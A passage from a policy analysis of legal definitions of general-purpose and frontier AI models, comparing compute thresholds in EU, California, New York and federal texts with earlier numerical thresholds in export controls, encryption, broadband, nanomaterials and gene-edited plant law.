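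**A large weather model** fails the EU's general-purpose test for the same reason. Whether it is an AI system depends on its design. The guidelines exclude machine learning that only speeds up part of a traditional physics simulation, such as the behaviour of clouds, but a model that learns the whole forecast from past weather seems to qualify. Microsoft researchers call their weather model Aurora a "foundation model" because they adapted it to forecast air pollution and ocean waves as well, but a court applying California's definition would have to decide whether several kinds of forecast amount to a wide range of tasks. The answer has no legal effect for now, because such models fall far below California's compute threshold.

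**A small model that imitates a large one** is the most important case for AI policy. When the European Commission tests whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating that model's parameters. This excludes the large model's training, so the small model may well fall below the threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations. If it has learned to write, translate and program competently, it is still general-purpose under the exception for capable models below that threshold. It probably also meets California's definition of a foundation model, provided the large model's answers count as a broad data set. Both definitions therefore identify the kind of model correctly, and if the stricter duties don't apply to it, the reason is the separate threshold for those duties.

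### Are these definitions too broad?

Critics often complain that definitions like these cover far too much. Federal and EU law both treat a spam filter as AI. When the general-purpose guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might have been. Few of these models were anywhere near the frontier.

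Defenders reply that this part of a definition only identifies the kind of AI covered, and that other criteria narrow it. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to any duties under the AI Act, because the act's prohibitions, high-risk rules and transparency requirements each have their own conditions. SB 53 applies a compute threshold and exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from some duties.

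A broad definition also helps a law cover new products. Companies now sell "AI agents", which carry out tasks with little supervision. The AI Act does not define the term, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* says that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them. A definition that described the chatbots of 2023 in detail might have needed an amendment to cover agents.

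The reply works only if the law applies its narrowing criteria before it imposes any duties. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is nowhere near the most advanced. Vague wording also does more harm in the EU. Almost any language model trained with enough compute to meet California's threshold will obviously be general, so its developer need not worry about the exact meaning of "generality of output". Many specialised models for speech, music and images meet the EU's much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and their developers have to decide whether "significant generality" describes them.

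A core that is too narrow is harder to fix than one that is too broad, because later criteria can only narrow it further. Suppose a developer trains a model solely on genetic sequences and it turns out to be good at designing dangerous viruses. A law whose core is limited to general-purpose models would not cover it, however low the compute threshold. The interim definition in Biden's order avoided this problem by starting from "any model" and setting a separate compute threshold for biological models. A legislature with the same concern could do the same, or it could keep the core limited to general-purpose models and regulate biological models separately.

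## Numbers and descriptions in earlier technology laws

A separate compute threshold for biological models would add to the numerical thresholds that lawmakers have used for decades. They have used processing speed to restrict computer exports, key length to regulate encryption, connection speed to define broadband and particle size to define nanomaterials. European law on genetically modified organisms relied instead on a description, which also went out of date.

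### Rules and standards

Legal scholars usually treat the choice between numbers and descriptions as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the difference by when a law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, but a judge or official gives a standard most of its content afterwards, when deciding whether someone's conduct was reasonable.

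A rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out in advance what speed is safe. It costs less to apply, since drivers and police can read the number off a sign. The rule is therefore cheaper overall if enough people will use it:

extra cost of writing the rule < number of uses × saving per use

Suppose a precise rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard and saves $10,000 in legal advice and argument each time a company applies it. The rule pays for itself after 200 uses. But if only 30 companies a year apply it and it goes out of date after three years, it will have saved only $900,000 when the agency has to write a new one. This calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes, which may be larger than the legal costs.

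*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates the amount of detail in a law from the time when lawmakers supply it. A speed limit could vary with rain, traffic and the age of the car and still be a rule. Kaplow argues that the common criticism that rules cover too much or too little tends to rest on comparing a simple rule with a judge who weighs everything. Legislators seldom write such elaborate rules, though, so the criticism still has some merit in practice.

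### Supercomputers

In the 1990s, the United States required a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the buyers might use them for military work. The limit was in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from a machine's design. Some of the changes were:

| Date | Limit for countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
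| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

According to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised them nearly a thousandfold. They usually did so because ordinary computers kept getting faster. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), for example, justified that year's increase by citing continuing progress in the industry.

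Even so, the limit did not keep up with the computing power buyers could assemble. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective because the limit applied to individual machines, and anyone could link many uncontrolled ones into a cluster. Clusters made from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. One research centre in India, a country subject to the limit, had built its own cluster.

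Government experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that clusters were easier to build than to operate. In October 2001, a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone supercomputer, while the State Department argued that clustering had made the machines impossible to control. If the Defense Department was right, the limit still kept a useful capability from foreign militaries.

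The 2002 increase may have come too early. The president had to justify each change to Congress, and the report justifying this one predicted that computers of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002. The prediction came from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit. When GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the report, only one was making such a machine, and some of the others had no plans to make one.

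By then the unit, MTOPS, was also a problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted short, simple operations that cheap chips performed for multimedia. Counting them overstated the scientific power of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish these machines from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were more useful for national security work.

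The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. A vector machine therefore reached the 0.75 limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. Officials had considered other measures, such as counting processors or including memory speed, but these raised new problems of definition or required companies to reveal more trade secrets. The new unit also went out of date, and governments raised its limit after international meetings in 2009, 2013 and 2015, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

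Officials could easily forget to update secondary limits. One provision exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review of licence applications. In 1998 the main limit rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer had any effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted eight years later that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it. Another limit, for anti-terrorism controls, was still 6 MTOPS in 2006, roughly the speed of the Intel 386, a chip from 1985.

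Companies can also design products to fit under a limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data transfer to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower data transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the criteria a year after the first rule and dropped data transfer speed.

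### Encryption keys

In the early 1990s, US law treated encryption software as a munition. An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and an eavesdropper who lacks it can try every possible key until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Officials mainly cared whether American intelligence agencies could read messages sent abroad, and key length was a fairly direct measure of that.

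From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, for instance, made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez decrypted a message encrypted with the export version in eight days, mostly using ordinary workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

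The government raised the general limit to 56 bits at the end of 1998, which multiplied the number of possible keys by 65,536. But in July of that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had already found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. The 56-bit threshold stayed on the control list, but it now mostly determined which products needed paperwork.

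Key length worked well as a measurement as long as officials compared keys of the same type. A 512-bit key for RSA, a method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, is much weaker than an ordinary 128-bit key, so the control list sets separate limits for the two. The export policy caused more trouble. Students could soon break the keys that had been kept weak enough for American intelligence agencies to break, and foreign companies could sell stronger products to the same customers. In 2015, after the limit had ended, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

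### Broadband

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to report regularly on whether Americans are getting "advanced telecommunications capability", which the Act describes as a connection good enough for high-quality voice, data, graphics and video. The FCC chose the minimum speeds that meet this description and can change them by a vote of its commissioners.

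| Year | Minimum download speed | Minimum upload speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 200 kilobits per second | 200 kilobits per second |
| 2010 | 4 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
| 2015 | 25 megabits per second | 3 megabits per second |
| 2024 | 100 megabits per second | 20 megabits per second |

In 1999 the FCC set the threshold for broadband at 200 kilobits per second, reasoning that this speed would let people change web pages as fast as they could turn the pages of a book. The threshold stayed in place for eleven years, even as online video became common. In the last few of those years, many people counted as having broadband in official statistics even though their connections were too slow for what most users did online. When the FCC raised the threshold again in 2015, about 55 million Americans, or 17% of the population, had no broadband available under the new definition,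 although their connections were no slower than before.

The number also affects the FCC's powers. If the commission finds that broadband is not reaching people soon enough, the act requires it to take immediate action. Commissioners who want to do more therefore have a reason to prefer a high number, and their opponents have a reason to prefer a low one. The votes in 2015 and 2024 both split three to two.

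Speed is a result that customers care about, but it is only part of a good connection. A satellite link can be fast enough to qualify and still make conversation awkward, because a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a distant satellite and back down, and the reply takes as long again. And when Congress copies the speed standard into another law, that law doesn't change when the FCC updates the standard. A 2021 programme with $42 billion for broadband defines a home as "unserved" if it lacks a connection of 25 megabits per second down and 3 up, which was the FCC's standard at the time. The definition stayed the same when the FCC adopted a higher standard in 2024.

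### Nanomaterials

Very small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) covers a material if at least half of its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in one or more dimensions. The definition is based on size alone, not hazard, and includes natural as well as manufactured materials.

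The Commission acknowledged that its numbers fit the science only loosely. Its scientific advisers reported that 100 nanometres was a common convention, with no evidence that it was the right limit. They had suggested a threshold of 0.15% of particles, but the Commission chose 50% because the lower figure would have covered a great many materials. It allowed individual laws to go as low as 1% where health or safety justified it. It also classed three kinds of carbon material, including graphene flakes, as nanomaterials even when they measure less than 1 nanometre.

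The share refers to the number of particles, not their weight. In a powder where half the particles are spheres 50 nanometres wide and half are spheres of the same substance 1,000 nanometres wide, each large sphere weighs 8,000 times as much as a small one. The small spheres make up only about 0.01% of the weight, but the powder still counts as a nanomaterial.

Counting tiny particles is difficult, and different methods can give different answers. The 2011 definition therefore allows surface area as a proxy in some cases. A material counts as a nanomaterial if its surface area exceeds 60 square metres per cubic centimetre. For spheres, surface area divided by volume is 6 divided by the diameter, so a diameter of 100 nanometres gives exactly 60. A high surface area can show that a material is covered, but a material with a low surface area is still covered if a particle count shows that it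 is a nanomaterial. A one-way test like this might suit other laws whose proxies tend to miss cases.

The European Commission planned to review the definition by December 2014, but the review ran from 2013 to 2021. The *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (European Commission, 2022) kept the size range and still did not use hazard as a criterion. It limited the definition to solid particles and clarified several terms. ANSES (2023), the French agency for health and safety, objected that the new version excluded too many very small objects whose effects deserve assessment.

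Neither recommendation binds anyone until a law adopts its wording. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, noted in June 2025 that several laws still used the 2011 definition, including the EU's main chemicals regulation. The numbers have therefore long been stable, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because the Commission never claimed that they marked where danger begins.

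### Gene-edited plants

EU law defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) by description, with no numerical test. Under a 2001 directive, a GMO is an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. GMOs need a risk assessment and authorisation before release. The directive exempts organisms made by certain techniques, including mutagenesis, which changes an organism's existing DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2001 this mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which caused many random mutations, and looking for useful ones.

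About a decade later, researchers developed CRISPR, a tool that can change DNA at a chosen place. A French farmers' union and several associations argued in court that plants made this way should face the GMO rules. The French court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the exemption for mutagenesis applied to the newer techniques. In January 2018 one of the Court's advisers, Advocate General Michal Bobek, said the exemption generally did apply to them.

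The Court disagreed that July, in case C-528/16. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) explains that organisms from every kind of mutagenesis are GMOs, and that only techniques with conventional uses and a long safety record are exempt. The judges relied on the directive's preamble, which gives that record as the reason for the exemption. They also said that the newer techniques might carry risks like those of moving genes between species and could produce new varieties much faster than the older techniques.

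Many plant scientists were dismayed. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes the Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson, who had grown an edited cabbage and photographed it before and after the ruling. "It's still the same plant," he said, but it was now legally a GMO. A plant with a single deliberate change was regulated even though one with thousands of random mutations from radiation was exempt. The Court's caution depended on how much experience people had with a technique, so it is easier to defend as a reading of the directive than as a judgement about any particular plant.

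The ruling was also hard to enforce. If an edited plant has the same DNA sequence as one that arose naturally or through ordinary breeding, no laboratory test can distinguish them, so an inspector has to rely on what the breeder discloses.

The EU has now adopted a reform. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories of edited plants. Category 1 plants escape most of the GMO rules, because their changes could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding. For plants with targeted mutations, the regulation tests this with numbers:

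- Each inserted or substituted stretch of DNA can be at most 20 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) long, but deletions can be any length.
- Each protein-coding sequence can have at most three changes.
- The plant can have at most 20 changes per basic set of chromosomes, which gives a limit of 40 for a plant with two sets and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change. Edited plants outside category 1 are in category 2 and stay under the GMO rules.

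This approach still depends partly on the process used to produce a plant, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes it as regulating the final plant instead. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of the reform, points out that the EU did not amend the definition of a GMO, and edited plants still fall within it. Breeders must also show which technique produced the plant, and organic farmers may not use even category 1 plants. The rule on herbicides depends on process too. The regulation's preamble says that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", but a tolerant plant from ordinary breeding does not need GMO authorisation.

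According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old rules until it applies from 17 July 2028. The correction will therefore take effect ten years after the ruling. Much of that delay came from political disagreement about modified crops, which a numerical definition would not have resolved. The new numbers should be easier to correct, since the Commission can amend them without a new act if it publishes scientific evidence that they no longer reflect what nature and conventional breeding can produce.

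### Inputs, processes and results

A measure can describe an input or a result, depending on what the law is meant to control. Processing speed, for example, is a result of a computer manufacturer's work and an input to a weapons designer's. Connection speed is close to the result that Congress wanted from broadband. The old GMO rules depended on the process used to make an organism, while training compute is an input to a model's capabilities.

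People usually know a technology's inputs and processes early. A breeder knows on the first day whether a project involves gene editing, but can count the genetic changes only after sequencing the plant. However, a law based on inputs or processes may treat identical products differently, as happened with Jansson's cabbage. It may also become less effective when people find another way to achieve the same result, as the builders of computer clusters did.

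A law based on results avoids both problems if officials can measure the result reliably. But a measurable result may still be a poor guide to the harm. For example, the number of changes in a plant's DNA is little help in judging whether the plant is poisonous, and a powder can be a nanomaterial and still be harmless.

These histories are only a partial guide to AI. Officials kept raising the supercomputer limits because denying machines to foreign buyers is pointless once those buyers can get equivalent ones elsewhere. A safety law requires developers to manage a risk, and that risk remains when more companies sell models that pose it. A legislature that raised an AI threshold merely because ordinary models had reached it could exempt models it had good reason to worry about.

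Some of the earlier laws also used numbers whose meaning changed less over time. A 40-bit key has the same number of possible values in any year, even though computers search them faster, and a 25-megabit connection always carries the same amount of data per second. But as training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold can miss increasingly capable models, while growing training budgets push other models over it.

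The plant reform could use conventional breeding as a baseline because farmers and consumers have long experience with its products. No class of advanced AI models has a comparable record. Regulators also cannot treat a model as a finished object, as they can a bag of powder, because someone may train it further after release or connect it to tools that let it do more.

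## Setting a training-compute threshold

Most laws on advanced AI models use a fixed number of training operations as a threshold. Developers estimate a model's total from either its design or the computers that trained it.

### Estimating training compute

The estimate from the design uses the same formula as the European Commission's figures for small models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, D is the number of training tokens, and N counts only the parameters the model uses for each token.

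The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer of the model and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. This takes about four operations per parameter, because at each layer the computer calculates how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The formula leaves out some work, mainly comparisons between tokens, but this adds little unless the texts are very long.

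Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 for models with systemic risk, but well under half of California's.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides most of the parameters into groups and sends each token through a few of them. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

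6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure is below both thresholds. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their full speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the training time. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At 40% of full speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 10,000 of these chips would need about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 operations.

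The two methods seldom agree exactly. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models accept either, as long as the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. Heim and Koessler think the choice of method is not critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for someone tracking the industry, but it does not help a developer whose estimate comes to 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold of 10^26.

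The legal texts also differ slightly from engineers' practice. President Biden's order on AI defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and the AI Act uses the same wording. If regulators took this literally and counted assignments, which just store values, every total would be higher than the formula gives, but nobody seems to count that way. The American texts say "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid them by switching to whole-number arithmetic. None of these laws weights operations by their precision, whereas the export rules for supercomputers did.

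### From a federal stopgap to state law

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the figure of 10^26 operations into American law as a temporary definition. The order required companies to tell the government about their planned and current training of "dual-use foundation models", their security measures, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

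The order also required owners to report computing clusters whose machines shared a data centre and a fast enough network, if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. The government would therefore have learned about clusters that could quickly train a covered model, even if nobody had announced plans to train one.

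*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading model. The threshold was therefore a little above what developers had already used, and it would cover the next generation of models. Maldonado objects that it has no strong technical basis. This is hard to dispute, since nobody had evidence that a particular danger begins at 10^26. The Commerce Department proposed reporting rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

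By then, California's legislators had taken up the number too. The version of SB 1047 that the state's senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *or* used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. As training methods improved, the second test would have covered models that used less compute. The final version dropped it and required instead that the training take more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that this change removed a safeguard against missing dangerous models and added one against covering cheap ones.

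It also says that the cost test changed nothing at first, because more than 10^26 operations would have cost over $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost only $70 million, using a chip rental price they call rather optimistic. If they were right, the cost test would have exempted models trained with up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations from the start. They also report that the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a fixed cost floor works like a compute threshold that doubles at the same pace. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

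SB 53, which became law a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold but has neither the performance test nor the cost test.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

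The amendment, signed in March 2026, repealed the original article and substituted California's definition almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). A model that passes 10^26 operations is now covered whatever its training cost, but a distilled model is covered only if its own total passes 10^26. The aim of making the definition more specific can explain only part of this change. The cost test depended on what the developer "reasonably assessed" at average market prices, which is harder to check than a number of operations. But the distillation clause was already fairly specific, and removing it left a known route around the threshold.

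Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same threshold. So does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that two members of the U.S. House released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft differs by also excluding developers with revenue of $50 million or less and by blocking, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models. If Congress passed the draft in that form, the federal definition would probably displace those of the three states, with little effect on which models are covered.

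| Text | Compute threshold | Other tests for the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim definition | 10^26, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10^26 | *Or* enough compute to expect the performance of a 2024 model above 10^26 | Amended |
| SB 1047, final | 10^26 | *And* cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
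| SB 53 | 10^26 | *And* a foundation model | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, original | 10^26 | *And* compute cost above $100 million; *or* distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Replaced March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | *And* a foundation model | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 | 10^26 | *And* a foundation model | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | *And* a foundation model | Discussion draft |
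| AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | *And* a general-purpose model; creates only a presumption | Applies since August 2025 |

### Defining coverage or creating a presumption

The EU's threshold is one-tenth of California's and has a different legal effect. In California, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model's actual performance doesn't affect whether it meets that definition.

In the EU, the legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can submit evidence against the presumption. Maldonado explains that a provider can do this by showing that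 its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria that include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* therefore calls the threshold sufficient but not necessary for coverage, although it is sufficient only until the provider rebuts the presumption.

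Llama 3.1 405B is presumed to have systemic risk in the EU unless Meta shows otherwise, but it isn't a frontier model in California. DeepSeek-V3 is below both thresholds. If its capabilities matched those of the leading models, the Commission could designate it as having systemic risk, while a California official could only recommend that the legislature change the law.

A presumption mainly changes who has to produce evidence. The provider of a weak model above the threshold has to pay for tests showing that it is weak, while the Commission has to notice a strong model below the threshold and make the case for including it. Most developers can still rely on the threshold, so the law works as a rule for them and as a standard in disputed cases.

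To rebut the presumption, a provider in the EU only has to show that its model is less capable than the best models, and ordinary comparative tests can often do that. It does not have to show that the model lacks a capability, which Pistillo and colleagues warn is far harder than showing that it has one. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because there is little to test before training ends. A provider can therefore hardly rebut the presumption in time to avoid duties that begin during training.

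### What goes into the total

A threshold also needs a rule about which computation counts. According to Pistillo and colleagues, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training and leave out test runs and later refinements. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that the law do the same. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training, and that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of data) usually added only about 1%. They also argued that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring again each time would burden all of them.

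California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, instead counts both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. New York and Illinois copied this rule. It looks like the better choice, since reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model under this rule, but would not if only pre-training counted.

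None of the three states defines "material". The federal draft would, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" among the defined terms.

The wording also creates a problem when two companies contribute to the same model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But California and New York define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the threshold. Neither company has used that much by itself. On a literal reading, the model is a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for it. Illinois's definition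 leaves out the words about what the person has used, so the second company would have a weaker defence there.

Under the final version of SB 1047, which was vetoed, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A smaller modification would have created only a "derivative" of the original.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

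The proportional rule spares the many companies that make small adjustments, but its weakness is that the cut-off rises with the original model's training compute. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning with 4 × 10^25 FLOP could have produced a new covered model regardless of how much compute was used to train the original. Under the EU's rule, a company that did the same amount of fine-tuning on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would not take on a provider's duties, even if the fine-tuning gave the model a dangerous capability.

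The EU also counts some computation that the states do not mention. A recital to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation, which means using one model to write training text for another. Writing text takes only forward passes, or about two operations per parameter for each token. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If training a new model on this text took another 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. The state laws refer to computing for the "original training run", and a developer could argue that preparing the data comes before it.

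### The case for compute

The fullest arguments for compute thresholds come from Heim and Koessler and from Pistillo and colleagues. Heim co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent support.

Their most persuasive argument is that developers know before training starts roughly how much compute a large model will take. They have to reserve and pay for thousands of chips, so they plan large training runs carefully. A law can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting a half-finished model from theft. SB 53 relies on this by covering developers who have started training and *intend* to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

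Compute is also easy to check. A developer can calculate it from a few figures, and cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers. An outsider could use those records to check a developer's total without seeing the model's design or training data. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has no agreed standard for measuring and reporting compute, and that a developer might split training between several suppliers to hide the total. They describe proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold as well.

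The link between training compute and capability is based on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found in how a model's loss changes with training compute. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers. It falls fairly smoothly as developers increase compute along with data and model size, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps only reflect all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Even so, a small improvement in loss may separate a model that cannot complete a dangerous task from one that can, and scaling laws do not predict where this will happen.

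With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold also gets a weaker model, whereas it can often change a test score without changing the model much. This argument for using compute is weaker when training methods change. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a result that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after two and a half years.

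Refinements after pre-training also make the threshold harder to choose. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. One response is to lower the threshold to leave a safety margin. For example, if models pre-trained with 10^26 operations were expected to be dangerous, and refinements could match the effect of 20 times more compute, the threshold would have to be 5 × 10^24 operations. That is half the EU's figure, so it would cover many more models that pose little danger.

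Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers, universities and hobbyists. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a model at the EU's threshold cost about $7 million in 2024, and $70 million at California's. This protection weakens as chips improve. If prices keep halving every two years or so, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $20 million by 2028. This is one reason the states also look at revenue.

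Both papers recommend compute only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler compare it to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before fully assessing the ecological risk. They think crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a few precautions that the developer can drop if they prove unnecessary. The test results should then determine the developer's other duties. They reason that a crude measure can justify cheap and provisional duties, but expensive or permanent ones need a measure that tracks the risk more closely.

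SB 53 roughly follows this pattern. It uses training compute to select models, then requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how they will respond. The second step doesn't cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations, so the compute filter works only if few of those models are dangerous.

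## Checking the threshold against real models

To check whether a threshold works, a legislature needs a list of the models the threshold covers and a list of the models the law is meant to cover. Comparing the lists shows how many of the intended models the threshold misses and how many other models it covers by mistake.

Suppose there are 20 models in the world, and 8 are in the target because they could help cause a catastrophe. One proposed compute threshold catches 10 models, 6 of them in the target. Another, ten times lower, catches 16, including all 8 in the target.

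| Invented example | High line | Line ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Models caught | 10 | 16 |
| Share of the target caught | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Share of catches that are correct | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless models caught | 4 | 8 |

Recall is the share of target models that a threshold covers, and precision is the share of covered models that are targets. Lowering a threshold never reduces recall, because the lower threshold still covers every model that the higher one did, but it often reduces precision. The low threshold's precision of 50% is not much better than the 40% that a law would achieve by covering all 20 models.

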